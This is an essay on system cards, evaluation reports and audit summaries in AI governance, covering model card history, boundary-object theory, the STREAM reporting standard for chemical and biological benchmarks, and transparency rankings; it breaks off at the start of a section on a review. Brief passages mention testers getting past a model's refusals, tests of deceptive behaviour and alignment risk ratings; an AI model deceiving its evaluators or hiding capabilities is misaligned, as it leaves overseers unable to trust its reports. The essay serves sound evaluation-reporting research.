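# System cards, evaluation reports and audit summaries as shared reference points in AI governance

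## What these documents are, and what sharing one can and cannot do

Companies that build large AI models usually publish a document with each major release, describing what the model can do, how they tested it and why they decided to release it. Government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute test many of the same models and publish their own findings, as do independent organisations such as METR, a non-profit that measures how long a task an AI model can complete. Regulators, hospitals buying software, campaigners and company lawyers quote from these reports, often from the same page and for opposite purposes.

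Every such report is based on model evaluations, which are structured tests of what an AI model can do, tends to do, or can be made to do. A tester might give a model several hundred chemistry questions and count the right answers. Another might give it an office task that it could complete by cheating and record how often it cheats, or hire people to try to get it to break its safety rules. Results depend heavily on elicitation, meaning the prompting, tools and effort that testers use to draw out the model's best performance.

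An evaluation report is any document that presents the results of such tests, whoever wrote it. A system card, which some developers call a model card or model report, is a developer's account of its own model, covering capabilities, safety tests, safeguards and the reasons for release. Occasionally a third-party evaluator, a body outside the developer, examines the developer's systems or internal practices. The public then sees an audit summary, usually much shorter than the material the auditor saw. The conclusions of many system cards also depend on a threshold, a level of capability or risk that the developer has set in advance and at which it says it will add safeguards or hold a model back. For example, a developer that has promised extra security for any model able to help someone build a biological weapon runs its biology tests largely to find out whether the new model has that ability.

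People use these labels loosely in practice, which misleads readers. *Model Cards, System Cards, and Evaluation Reports*, a 2026 post from The AI Research Center, ties each name to a different object. A model card covers a model, a system card covers a whole product, including the filters, tools and human checks around the model, and an evaluation report covers a single inquiry. If a company adds web browsing to its customer-service product but keeps the same model, the model card may stay accurate while the product's risks change. Treating a test of the model alone as evidence about the product is therefore a mistake, however carefully the test was done.

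The people who write and promote these documents do not agree on who should read them. *AI System Disclosures* (2024), from the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), drew on comments from companies, researchers and campaigners. Hugging Face, a platform on which developers share models, had a model's prospective users in mind. The Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society, had in mind experts and trained members of the community. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, saw the documents as a starting point for regulators' investigations, and the US Chamber of Commerce wanted something an average person could understand. A group of researchers at Berkeley told the agency that long cards and audit results, though important, "are not serving the needs of users or affected people and communities". Affected people are those who bear the consequences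 of an AI system, whether or not they use it. For example, a patient whose scan goes through an AI triage tool may never learn the tool's name.

### From a page or two to two hundred

The short standard document for AI models goes back to *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018), by Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, most of them then at Google. The paper recommended that anyone who releases a trained model also publish a sheet on its performance, so that people would not use the model in unsuitable settings. Until then, according to *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022), developers had compared models mainly by scores over a whole test set. Such a score can hide poor performance on a small group. A smile detector that is right 95% of the time overall may be right 80% of the time for a group that makes up a tenth of the photographs, and about 97% of the time for everyone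 else.

The proposed remedy, as *A framework for fostering transparency in shared artificial intelligence models* (2021) describes it, was to report performance separately for cultural, demographic and phenotypic groups and for combinations of them, and to explain the choice of groups and metrics. The template had nine sections: model details, intended use, relevant factors, metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative analyses, ethical considerations, and caveats and recommendations. Mitchell and colleagues filled it in for two models, one that detects smiling faces and one that detects toxic comments. The card was to take up "a page or two", according to *Providing Assurance and Scrutability on Shared Data and Machine Learning Models* (2021), and was partly for less technical people who had to judge whether a model suited their purpose.

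Model cards spread fast. *Documenting Ethical Considerations in Open Source AI Models* (2024) records that Hugging Face made them the default document on its platform, and that Google and Salesforce adopted them for their public models. In *What's documented in AI?* (2024), Weixin Liang and colleagues examined some 32,000 cards on Hugging Face and found that the sections on evaluation, limitations and environmental impact were among those developers filled in least often. Their intervention study also found that model cards had a moderate effect on downloads. This is some evidence that cards matter to people choosing a model, although downloads don't measure what those people understood.

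In February 2022 Meta introduced what it called system cards, which were meant to show step by step how a whole system turns an input into a ranking or a prediction. Meta argued that a model seldom works alone. Its image classifiers all predict what is in a picture, but one may be part of a system that flags harmful content and another part of a system that recommends posts. A card about the classifier alone leaves out most of what matters to a person whose post is removed.

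OpenAI took over the name and changed the emphasis. The system card it published with GPT-4 in March 2023 was mainly about what could go wrong, from false statements to help with weapons, and what the company had done about it. In the technical report for the same model, OpenAI withheld the model's size, architecture, training data and hardware. In its comment to NTIA, OpenAI defended the system-level format by arguing that a system's impacts depend on its uses and on measures such as access controls and monitoring for abuse, so outsiders can reasonably expect to read about those. This is a fair point, but the format also moved away from Mitchell and colleagues' original question of which people a model works for.

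NTIA compared several disclosures of that period and found they had little in common. Google's card for PaLM 2 covered intended uses and known limitations but gave little detail about training data. Meta's card for its first LLaMA model broke the training data down by source (for example, 67% from CCNet, a collection of filtered web pages, and 4.5% from GitHub). Months later, its card for Llama 2 referred only to a new mix of publicly available data. BLOOMZ, a model from an open research project called BigScience, came with a concise card and a separate, detailed account of its datasets. NTIA complained that these differences leave readers unable to tell whether a developer is withholding information or doesn't have it.

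By 2026 a frontier developer's system card can run to 200 pages or more, most of it test results. Developers use the term for different things. OpenAI's August 2025 card for GPT-5 describes a product in which a router sends each request to a faster model or a slower one that reasons at length, with smaller models as a fallback, but its evaluations concentrate on particular models within that product. Anthropic's cards cover a model's capabilities, its safety evaluations and the decision to deploy it. In both cases the developer is reporting on itself, so even a long card is only a disclosure until someone else checks it.

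### Cooperating without consensus

Sociologists of science use the term "boundary object" for something that many groups use together but understand differently. Star and Griesemer (1989) developed the concept in *Institutional Ecology, 'Translations' and Boundary Objects*, drawing on the early decades of the Museum of Vertebrate Zoology at Berkeley.

Annie Alexander, an amateur naturalist and heir to a Hawaiian sugar and shipping fortune, founded the museum in 1908 and paid for nearly everything. She wanted a record of California's vanishing nature. Joseph Grinnell, the first director, wanted to develop his theory that changes in the environment drive natural selection, and he needed thousands of specimens with exact notes on where and when each animal had lived. Amateur collectors enjoyed the expeditions and wanted legitimacy for their conservation work. Trappers wanted money, and Alexander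 complained that they could hardly ever be persuaded to kill an animal without hitting it on the head, which broke the skull. The university's administrators were interested in the funds and the prestige.

These people never came to share a view of what the museum was for, yet they worked together for decades. Star and Griesemer credit standard methods and what they called boundary objects. Grinnell told collectors exactly how to preserve an animal and how to record its habitat and time of capture, but not why, so nobody had to accept, or even know, his views on evolution. Boundary objects are flexible enough for each group to adapt to its own needs, and robust enough to stay recognisably the same as they pass between groups. They included specimens, field notes and the map of California. The collectors' maps looked like road maps, with trails and campsites, while the biologists' maps were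 full of shaded "life zones", an ecological abstraction. Both used the same state outline, so everyone could recognise the place they showed.

Star and Griesemer concluded that cooperation does not need consensus. Groups can do useful joint work around an object even if they dispute its meaning or have never discussed it. They also acknowledged that there are worse ways to get everybody to use one representation, including coercion and silencing. They said their own account leaned towards the managers, because the letters of the director and the patron survived in the archives far more fully than the collectors' papers.

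A system card is much like the map, in that the developer and its critics share an outline (the model, the test and the score) but fill it in differently. The cards mostly lack Grinnell's other ingredient, the standard method. A zoologist told Star and Griesemer that a specimen without a label "is just dead meat", and a score is similarly of little use without the model version, the number of attempts and the tools the testers allowed. Reporting standards for evaluations are meant to supply this information.

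The concept of a boundary object became popular, but its inventor, Star, came to think people used it too loosely. In *This is Not a Boundary Object* (2010), she objected that most writers had kept only the idea that people interpret an object differently. She had also meant that the object takes its form from the information and work its users need, and that people move back and forth between a loose version they share and a precise version each group uses within its own work. If differing interpretations were enough, nearly anything would qualify. Her example was the American flag. According to Stoytcheva's *The American flag in context*, Star thought it uninteresting to call the flag a boundary object on the grounds that people see different things in it, and more useful to study the networks of people whose work it connects.

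By that stricter test, a system card is a boundary object for only some of its readers. A developer and a third-party evaluator do joint work around it when they have to settle which version of a model to test, and how. So do a developer's compliance staff and the regulator who checks the card against the law. A campaigner who quotes a paragraph in a press release shares no task with the company she is attacking, so for them the card is more like the flag. *The Boundaries of Boundary Objects (cont'd.)* argues that an object which links two communities may fail to reach a third, and may stop working for the first two as their needs change. The Berkeley researchers' complaint about long cards is an example, since a format that works for laboratories and evaluators may not help patients.

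Charlotte Lee's *Boundary Negotiating Artifacts* (2007) took the criticism further. She spent a year observing a team that was designing a travelling museum exhibition about dogs, and saw documents cause conflict as often as they resolved it. The exhibit designer, Martin, drew a concept map, a bubble diagram that grouped the exhibition's topics and ranked them by importance. He wanted it to get the curators to rethink the structure. The educators, who had already written a narrative for the exhibition, thought the map was an aid for laying out the displays. When the curators started to move the bubbles around, the educators found that they would have to rewrite their narrative and some finished label text. The problem arose because the team had no settled practice for what such a map was and who could change it, not because anyone had behaved badly.

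Lee called things like the concept map boundary negotiating artifacts. People use them to work out a meaning and a division of labour that are not yet settled. She argued that classic boundary objects depend on existing standards, which Grinnell and Alexander had the money and authority to set. New, complicated projects without an accepted leader produce boundary negotiating artifacts instead, some of which may later become boundary objects. One of her categories, the borrowed artifact, is especially relevant to AI governance. It is a document that someone takes from another group and uses in a way its makers did not foresee, as journalists, lobbyists and lawyers regularly do with system cards. For example, the fabrication coordinator on the dog exhibition, short of information, cut up the educators' narrative, the floor plan and the concept sketches and pasted the pieces onto his own sheets,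 one for each exhibit, without the makers' knowledge.

System cards currently look more like Lee's concept map, which was still being negotiated, than Grinnell's specimen labels, which followed a standard format. Developers have not agreed on what counts as a system card or how to report a test, and outsiders have no accepted right to change how a card is organized. Many disputes over individual cards are about what a system card is supposed to be.

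### Four kinds of agreement

Readers of a report can agree on at least four things: what was measured, what it shows, what risk is acceptable, and what to do. They can agree on some of these and disagree on others.

A developer tests its new model on 100 questions about laboratory troubleshooting. One, for example, gives the notes from a failed experiment with a virus and asks what went wrong. The model answers 44% correctly, while experts, each answering questions in their own speciality, average 22%. The developer publishes both figures in its system card, which a regulator, a hospital and a patients' group read. With 100 questions, chance could shift the model's score by about ten points in either direction, far less than its 22-point lead over the experts. All four parties accept the score and agree on what was measured.

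They disagree about what the result shows. The developer points out that the test is on paper, and that a beginner who can ask the model why a cell culture died might still fail to keep one alive. It concludes that the model stays below its threshold, which it had defined as "substantial help to people without training". The regulator reads the 44 correct answers as a sign that the model has know-how people normally pick up through years of failed experiments, and thinks the need for that know-how was one of the things keeping amateurs out. The hospital, whose laboratory would like help with its diagnostic tests, is most struck by the 56 wrong answers. It also suspects that questions on which experts score 22% are far harder than its own routine problems, in which case the result is a poor guide to how the model would do there. The patients' group notices that the test did not cover whether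 laboratory staff would catch a wrong answer before it affected someone's treatment.

Suppose they settle all that and, after further study, the four accept one set of estimates: unrestricted release would raise the yearly chance of a deliberate outbreak from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000, such an outbreak would kill 100,000 people, and faster diagnostic work would save 30 lives a year. The extra expected deaths come to 0.0001 × 100,000, or 10 a year. To the developer, saving 30 lives and losing ten looks like a case for release. The hospital, which would treat some of those 30 people, is inclined to agree. The regulator, which is accountable for catastrophes, sees a doubled risk and does not accept that saving 30 lives in each ordinary year makes up for the risk of 100,000 deaths in a single bad one. The patients' group represents people with weakened immune systems, who would die in an outbreak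 at a much higher rate than others. Its members ask why they should bear most of the ten expected deaths for the sake of a better total, and why nobody consulted them. All four have the arithmetic right but differ on what risk is acceptable, and the figure of 44% has no bearing on that.

People who agree on the rest can still disagree about what to do. The regulator and the patients' group may both find unrestricted release too dangerous. But the regulator wants the developer to block virology questions for everybody, while the patients' group wants hospital laboratories to keep access because its members depend on good diagnostics.

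The four parties can also agree on a policy before they agree on what the 44% shows. They might all accept a scheme in which only vetted laboratories can ask the model about viruses. The developer would keep a paying customer, the hospital would keep its tool, the regulator would get a list of users, and the patients' group would get both the diagnostics and a lower risk. Similarly, the trapper sold skins to a museum without being interested in its purposes. This kind of agreement may be enough for anyone who wants AI governance to function, but it is fragile, since each party has its own reason for staying in and will leave when that reason goes.

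### Whether better documents bring people together

Work on AI documentation often rests on the hope that good documents will lead people to agree, and that much of the dispute over AI would turn out to be confusion if developers reported the same things in the same way. The accounting firm PwC told NTIA that standardised reporting, with the evaluation criteria explained, would help build public trust. Most commenters who addressed the matter wanted comparable documents, and NTIA suggested that the federal government could make disclosures easier to access, as the Securities and Exchange Commission does with EDGAR, its database of company filings.

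When one developer lists its data sources by percentage and another describes them in a single vague sentence, readers cannot agree on what was measured and have to guess at everything that depends on it. Better documents clearly help with this. They also help somewhat with interpreting results, because a reader who knows how many attempts the model had and what the experts were allowed to look up is less likely to misread the score.

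The rival position is that documents can inform disputes but only discussion can settle them. The best-known earlier version of this view comes from environmental policy. In *How Science Makes Environmental Controversies Worse* (2004), the science policy scholar Daniel Sarewitz argued that research often sharpens a political conflict instead of ending it, because nature is complicated enough to supply each side with sound facts that fit its existing values. Different disciplines also come with different values. In the dispute over genetically modified crops, a plant geneticist tends to see precise control over a few genes, while an ecologist tends to see a new organism in an unpredictable system, and both are doing proper science. What looks like uncertainty is then partly a conflict between bodies of knowledge that don't fit together, and more research can widen it. Sarewitz concluded that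 people need to bring the conflict of values into the open and address it politically before science can help them reach the goal they have chosen.

His effect is easy to produce in the invented case. Someone runs a second study, in which beginners try a laboratory procedure at the bench, and 6 of 40 succeed with the model and 4 of 40 without it. The developer cites the study as proof that the model makes no real difference, because a gap of two people could easily be due to chance. The regulator cites it too, because a rise from 10% to 15% is a 50% increase and a study of this size could not have ruled out a much larger effect. With two studies instead of one, each side has a stronger case than before.

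But the same case also shows a limit to Sarewitz's pessimism. Suppose the four parties had agreed beforehand that the developer would hold the model back if it doubled beginners' success, from 10% to 20%. A study with about 200 people in each group would have roughly a four-in-five chance of detecting a rise that large, and all four parties would have reason to accept the result. Evidence settles a dispute quite well once people have agreed on what each result would mean. A threshold would be an agreement of this kind if more than one party had made it, but the developer usually sets it alone. A patients' group that rejects the threshold has no reason to accept a decision based on it, however good the study.

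In a second strand of research on science and policy, David Cash and colleagues asked why some scientific information changes what people do about environmental problems and much of it does not. They concluded in *Knowledge Systems for Sustainable Development* (2003) that the people concerned have to see the information as credible, relevant (their word was salient) and legitimate. Information is credible if its technical evidence and arguments hold up, relevant if it bears on a decision somebody actually faces, and legitimate if those who produced it were fair and took account of the values and interests of people who see things differently. Cash and colleagues also found that trying to strengthen one of these qualities often weakens another.

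The score of 44% is credible to all four parties. It is relevant to the regulator but much less so to the hospital, because nobody tried the hospital's own diagnostic tests. It has little legitimacy for the patients' group, which had no part in choosing the test or the threshold. Improving the report on one of these criteria can weaken it on another. A confidential annex with the actual virology questions would make the report more useful to the regulator but more suspect to everyone who could not read it. Involving patients in designing the test would make it more legitimate to them, but some virologists would trust it less.

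If Cash and colleagues are right, a developer could double the length of its system card and correct every flaw in its statistics without persuading the patients' group, because the group's objection was never to the statistics. Inclusive deliberation might persuade it. This is organised discussion in which affected groups, as well as experts and officials, weigh evidence and reasons before a decision. Those who expect convergence from better documents would instead predict that people who read the same full and clear report will draw closer on acceptable risk and on action, as well as on the score, without meeting. Experimenters can test the two predictions by giving people identical material and letting only some of them discuss it.

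## How a test result becomes a claim in a system card

In the invented case, all four parties accepted that the model scored 44% and the experts 22%, and they disagreed about what followed from those scores. Readers of real system cards often don't have enough information to accept the scores, because the developer makes a series of choices in turning a worry about misuse into a published percentage, and the card usually records only some of them.

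McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, listed what an outsider would need to know about those choices. Their reporting standard has 28 criteria in six groups, and they consulted 23 experts from governments, companies, universities and civil society while writing it. So far it covers only benchmarks (fixed sets of questions with a scoring rule) on chemical and biological weapons. Three of the same researchers, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the standard to reports from spring 2025 on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They chose these reports partly because they were among the most detailed available, so most other companies' reports would probably have done worse.

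### From a danger to a set of questions

A developer starts with a threat model, an account of who might do harm, by what route, and where an AI model could help them. If the concern is a lone amateur, the developer might test whether the model can work out why an experiment failed and fix it, whereas for a well-funded laboratory, the model's ability to supply new ideas matters more. The choice of threat model excludes most possible tests before anyone writes a question. Under STREAM's first group of criteria, the developer should state the threat model, say which results would "rule in" or "rule out" the dangerous capability, and print one example question with an answer.

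None of the three companies published an example. For Opus 4, Anthropic reported results on a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons and the steps for turning an agent into a weapon. Reed and colleagues complained that a reader can't tell whether the model had to recall facts or make a plan, or whether the answers were summaries or detailed technical explanations. The test is also small enough that each question is worth about three percentage points, and chance alone could move a score near 50% by about 17 points in either direction.

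Developers have reasons to keep questions private. A published question might help an attacker or end up in the training data of the next model, which would then have learned the answer. Reed and colleagues suggest publishing a single question with the most sensitive part, such as the name of the pathogen, blacked out. OpenAI did something similar in a 2024 study, so these concerns are not a large obstacle to publishing an example.

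The developer also chooses the answer format and the grading method. A multiple-choice test is easy to mark, but someone troubleshooting a failed experiment has no list of options to choose from. The o3 card explains that OpenAI changed ProtocolQA, a multiple-choice test about laboratory protocols, to open-ended answers to make it harder and more realistic. Open-ended answers have to be judged, often by another AI model. STREAM asks which model did the marking, how, and whether anyone compared its marks with a human's. Without that information, a reader can't tell whether a model scored well because it knows more virology or because its writing style earned higher marks from the grader.

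### One virology test, two results

In one case in the same o3 card, the answer format probably changed the conclusion. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, wrote the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks models to troubleshoot laboratory work with viruses. OpenAI ran an early version of it on o3 and on an older model, o1, and both scored 59%. Anyone reading those scores would think that o3 gave no more help with virology than o1, which was already on the market.

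OpenAI had used a format in which the model picks a single answer. After the o3 card came out, SecureBio published its recommended format, which requires the model to find every correct answer to a question, and then ran both models in it.

| Answer format | o1 | o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Pick one answer (OpenAI) | 59% | 59% |
| Find all correct answers (SecureBio) | 35% | 44% |

o3 now led o1 by nine points, about a quarter of o1's score. Reed and colleagues think the easier format may have been saturated, leaving a better model no room to score higher.

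A harder question format can widen the gap between two models' scores. As a simplified example, suppose each question had five statements, a model had to judge all five correctly, and its judgements were independent. A model that judges 81% of statements correctly would get about 35% of questions right (0.81⁵), and one that judges 85% correctly would get about 44% (0.85⁵). The four-point gap per statement becomes a nine-point gap per question. In the easy format, a model needs only one answer that it is fairly sure of, so a few more correct judgements will rarely change its pick.

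The harder format reveals a difference that the easier one hid, but it also exaggerates that difference, and neither 59% nor 44% is o3's "true" ability in virology. The two question sets also differed slightly, so subtracting one score from the other isn't valid. The finding of "no improvement over o1" applies only to the easier format. If OpenAI had based its decision on that comparison alone, the choice of format would have determined the outcome.

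OpenAI named the format in the card, and it could not have followed a recommendation that SecureBio had not yet published. But unlike with ProtocolQA, it did not explain how the format might affect the result. It also gave no confidence interval, which would at least have shown readers how large a difference could lie behind two scores of 59%.

### Drawing out a score

The next step is elicitation, in which the developer decides which version of the model to test, whether its safeguards are on, how to phrase the prompts, which tools to provide and how many attempts to allow. A model that refuses to answer will do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge. If the developer reports only that result, the model looks harmless until somebody gets past the refusals and obtains the answers. McCaslin and colleagues list this among the known ways a card can mislead.

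A low score may mean that the model can't do the task or that the testers did not try hard enough. OpenAI conceded in the o3 card that evaluations give only a lower bound on what a model can do. None of the three companies described its elicitation in full. They may have wanted to keep useful tricks from attackers or competitors. In such cases, Reed and colleagues suggest that the developer give the details to an independent third party, who can publicly confirm that the testers followed good practice.

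Even the name of the model can be ambiguous. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) announced a new version of GPT-5.6 Sol for ChatGPT, while users of OpenAI's coding product stayed on the old one. OpenAI distinguishes the two by month, July and August. A hospital that buys "GPT-5.6 Sol" has to know which version it has to look up the right safety scores.

The developer then chooses whether to report the average across runs or the best attempt, and whether to include a margin of error. Google gave labelled confidence intervals for Gemini 2.5 Pro on the virology test, but OpenAI and Anthropic did not do so for the same test.

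### Comparing the model with people

A score of 60% on an unfamiliar test means almost nothing unless you know how a competent person would score. OpenAI and Anthropic gave human scores for the virology test. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. The new model did somewhat better on each of six chemical and biological tests, which looks like steady, unremarkable progress.

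Reed and colleagues looked up expert scores for the same tests in published research and added them to Google's chart. Gemini 2.5 Pro was ahead of the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. With this comparison added, Google's unchanged results indicated that the model was roughly as good as specialists or better. Many people treat performance below specialist level as a natural reason to rule out a risk.

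Reed and colleagues acknowledge that the corrected chart is also flawed. The experts took the virology test in the harder format and Gemini took it in the easier one, so the comparison favors the model. STREAM accordingly asks for a description of who the people were, how the testers recruited and motivated them, and how their test differed from the model's, along with the human average.

Readers can also disagree about whether a report includes a baseline at all. The Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, compared several companies' tests in *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), which appears to credit Google's report with some human baselines. The two groups may have counted different things, since Reed and colleagues looked only at benchmarks, but the contents of a public document should be easy to agree on.

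### From the score to a risk level

Once a model has been tested, someone has to interpret the scores. STREAM asks developers to report their conclusion, the evidence that would have led to a different one, any notable disagreement over the results, and how long staff had to study them before release. The evidence that would have led to a different conclusion is the most important item, because if a developer would have called the model safe regardless of the scores, the tests played no part in the decision. An outsider can rule this out only if the developer says which scores would have changed its conclusion.

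OpenAI sets what it calls indicative thresholds before testing but did not publish them in the o3 card. Anthropic published a threshold for each benchmark but did not say how they combine. If a model crosses the threshold on three of six tests, a reader can't tell how close it came to a higher risk level. Reed and colleagues would accept a public list of results that the developer would find alarming, which could be revised later. They do not demand a rigid rule, because testers may have good reasons to weigh the evidence as a whole.

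*MERCI Cards* (2026) presents another card format, for AI systems in high-stakes fields, and tests it on a system that writes up statistical results. The system averaged 0.92 across the qualities scored. The paper acknowledges that it set no minimum for each quality beforehand, although its own format requires one. This makes it tempting to choose a threshold after seeing the results. With a minimum of 0.80 throughout, the system would have failed on two qualities, its comparison of methods and its account of limitations. Papers rarely disclose this about their own tests. The result shows how little an average tells a reader who cares about one particular failing.

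Developers also base claims on comparisons with their own earlier models. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, Anthropic reasoned that Opus 5 was no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which it had judged to pose very low alignment risk (the risk that a model itself pursues harmful ends), and that Opus 5 showed no new worrying tendencies. Such a rating is only as reliable as the earlier rating it starts from. In September, in the card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic alignment risk from very low to low. The change reflected greater uncertainty, rather than a test score, after disclosures about how models had behaved during cybersecurity evaluations.

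OpenAI uses scores in a similar way. In the card for GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI explained that it uses certain tests of harmful and deceptive behaviour mainly to check for regressions, where a new model does worse than an old one, and that it would investigate a more substantial decline. It did not specify how large that decline would have to be. Small declines can pass such a check at every release and still add up. If a failure rate rises by a tenth at each of five releases, it ends up 61% higher than it began, although no single comparison looked bad.

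Readers also concentrate on what has changed, to save time. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes very long reviews of system cards, explains in *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* that he does this because the cards now come so often. This is sensible for one person facing another 200 pages, but it means that a weakness present in every version gets less attention each time.

### What the three reports left out

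Some of STREAM's 28 criteria are alternatives. For example, a test is graded either by humans or automatically, and it either has a human baseline or doesn't. Reed and colleagues counted each set of alternatives once, for a total of 23 criteria. At least one report met 16 of these in part or in full for at least one test, and eight in full.

Any single test did much worse. ProtocolQA, the best in the o3 card, at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to it, and another test in the same card met 8 of 22. Anthropic's best test met 11 of 23, and Google's met 5 of 19. The companies had different strengths, such as Google's confidence intervals and its rivals' human baselines, so each could have improved its report a good deal by copying the others.

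There were seven criteria that none of the three met, including giving example questions, giving full elicitation details and stating what evidence would have changed the conclusion. The missing information would connect the test to the real world by showing what the danger looks like, how hard the testers tried, and what they would have done about a bad result.

The scoring deserves some trust because two researchers usually scored each test separately, all three then discussed their differences, and they sent the results to the companies for comment. But they had helped write the standard they were applying, and it did not exist when the companies published their reports. They acknowledge that other people could score the same reports differently. STREAM also grades only reporting, so a developer could meet every criterion by clearly describing a bad test.

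There does not seem to be a published STREAM scoring of any 2026 card. Such a scoring could have tested Reed and colleagues' impression that reports were becoming more detailed. The nearest thing is a looser comparison in *Model cards...collect 'em all?* (Campsie, Hall and wisdom, 2026), which covers 22 model and system cards and their supporting pages, about 476,000 words in all. The system cards averaged some 30,700 words. Cards have grown longer but have not become much easier to compare. Campsie and colleagues found that developers often run different tests, and that when they run the same one they may use different subsets of the tasks, different tools, or different amounts of reasoning effort.

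### Three more kinds of card

Other researchers have proposed formats, with confusingly similar names, to cover what STREAM omits or covers only in part.

*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes that each evaluation report state who the auditors were, what access and resources they had, how they were chosen and paid, and who reviewed their work. The paper scored 20 reports from developers and outside evaluators on a scale from 0 to 2. The reports averaged 1.25 for describing what was tested and 1.15 for how it was tested, but 0.35 for access and 0.15 for integrity, which covers how auditors were selected and paid. Every report by METR or a government AI institute scored zero on integrity, so readers could not tell from those reports whether the evaluators had a conflict of interest.

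*EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas et al., 2025) reviews 68 papers on evaluation reporting and sorts their complaints into three groups: outsiders can't repeat the tests, people can't find or understand the results, and nobody has a clear way to challenge them. For readers who want a short answer, it proposes a one-page summary of a single model. The card lists the languages tested, the score on each benchmark with the metric and type of prompt, any third-party assessment, and a procedure for disputing a claim. When the card was filled in for Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model from Alibaba, the whole safety section came out as "not available", a gap that readers would be much more likely to overlook in a long report.

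In *Evaluation Cards* (June 2026), Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues argue that earlier reporting formats were little used because they required busy people to fill in more forms. They built software to collect results scattered across leaderboards, papers and company posts, and to trace each score to the exact set of questions and scoring rule behind it. For instance, a claim that GPT-5 scored 0.994 on the mathematics benchmark MATH refers to a 500-question subset, as run by one organisation.

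Their database holds about 102,000 results for 5,816 models. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and scoring rule, at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test was missing. When a developer and an outsider both reported on the same thing, the outsiders supplied such settings 16.6% of the time and the developers never did. For 98.2% of the pairings of model and benchmark, only one party reported a result. When several organisations reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than 5% in about half the cases, so the virology test is probably not an exception.

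The three formats would each give a reader different information about o3's virology scores. An audit card would show who ran each test and what access they had to the model. An EvalCard would list the score with the type of prompt used. Evaluation Cards, if both results were in the database, would show OpenAI's 59% next to SecureBio's 44% and flag the difference in set-up. None of them would show whether either score indicates a dangerous level of capability, and each developer still decides whether to supply the information.

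### One company at the top and the bottom

Readers without time for a 30,000-word document may prefer a ranking. At the end of 2025, two groups of researchers published transparency scores for AI developers and placed xAI at opposite ends of their rankings.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. The average score was just under 41, down from 58 the year before. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney came last with 14 each.

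The fall from 58 is hard to interpret. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Stanford CRFM, 2025) explains that the team rewrote the indicators for 2025 and raised the bar for several of them. The team also scored four companies for the first time, two of which tied for last place. But scores also fell at companies that had been included before, with Meta going from 60 to 31 and Mistral from 55 to 18 (Stanford University, 2025). Wan and colleagues mention companies that withdrew information they used to publish, such as AI21 Labs, which disclosed the computing power used for training in 2024 but not in 2025. Developers probably did become less open, but the two averages don't show by how much. The team also found that companies that prepared their own transparency reports scored considerably higher, so a low score partly reflects unwillingness to take part.

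Wan and colleagues found that companies tend to publish evaluation results but say little about their methods. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests, which would help show whether the model had been trained on the test questions.

*AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) covered 50 models and placed xAI in the leading group, at about 80%, with Microsoft and Anthropic, but Anthropic was in the middle in the Index.

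The two groups mostly counted different things. In the Index, 20 of the 100 indicators are about training data, nine are about computing power, and 36 are about what happens after release, such as who uses the model and for what. Only ten concern risks and the measures against them. In the Atlas, the sections on critical risks and safety evaluation make up 45% of the score, and training data only 15%. A card like xAI's for Grok 4.1, which Mamirov and colleagues describe as concentrating on refusals, resistance to attack and dual-use risk, therefore does well in the Atlas and poorly in the Index.

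The scorers also differed. For the Index, researchers check each item by hand against a detailed definition. For the Atlas, three AI models voted on whether public information about a topic was detailed, mentioned or absent. The whole Atlas exercise cost less than $3, and the paper reports no check of the votes against human judgement. The paper's text describes 23 subsections, but its table of weights lists 36.

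And the timing differed. The Index team had finished scoring before October 2025, and xAI published the Grok 4.1 card in November.

Mamirov and colleagues say the main difference between their work and the Index is that they relied on public documents, while the Index's 2024 edition relied on reports that companies submitted. That difference doesn't apply to xAI in 2025, because the company prepared no report for the Index and the Index team also had to work from what it could find. In September 2026, Campsie and colleagues went further than either, calling Grok 4.6 the first Grok model with any extensive documentation.

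So a policymaker can truthfully cite xAI as one of the most transparent developers or one of the least, depending on the ranking. The Index is a better guide to what a company tells the public about its business, and the Atlas is a better guide to whether any document addresses a given safety topic. A person affected by a model will probably care about the Index's 36 indicators on use and consequences, most of which have no equivalent in the Atlas.

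Both rankings mainly cover models and the companies that make them, but more and more people use agents, which are products that let a model act by itself in a browser or in office software. The AI Agent Index, led by Leon Staufer, examined 30 leading agents as of the end of 2025. According to the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, developers had published a system card for the agent itself for only four of them: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Developers disclosed no internal safety results for 25 agents and no data from third-party tests for 23.

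Many of those agents run on models with long system cards, but Staufer points out that safety-relevant behaviour also comes from the agent's planning, tools and memory. Browser agents, which can buy things and log in to accounts, had the worst record, with 64% of the safety-related information missing. Anyone who cites the underlying model's card as evidence that such an agent is safe makes the same mistake as the company that added web browsing to its customer-service product and kept the old model card.

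### Simula's review of the Mythos 5 card

The main criticism in Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* is that a card can contain the right information and still leave most readers with the wrong impression. A security centre at the Norwegian research institute wrote the analysis while both models were offline under a US government order. The reviewers compared the card with four earlier ones from Anthropic and with cards from OpenAI and Google, but did not test the models.

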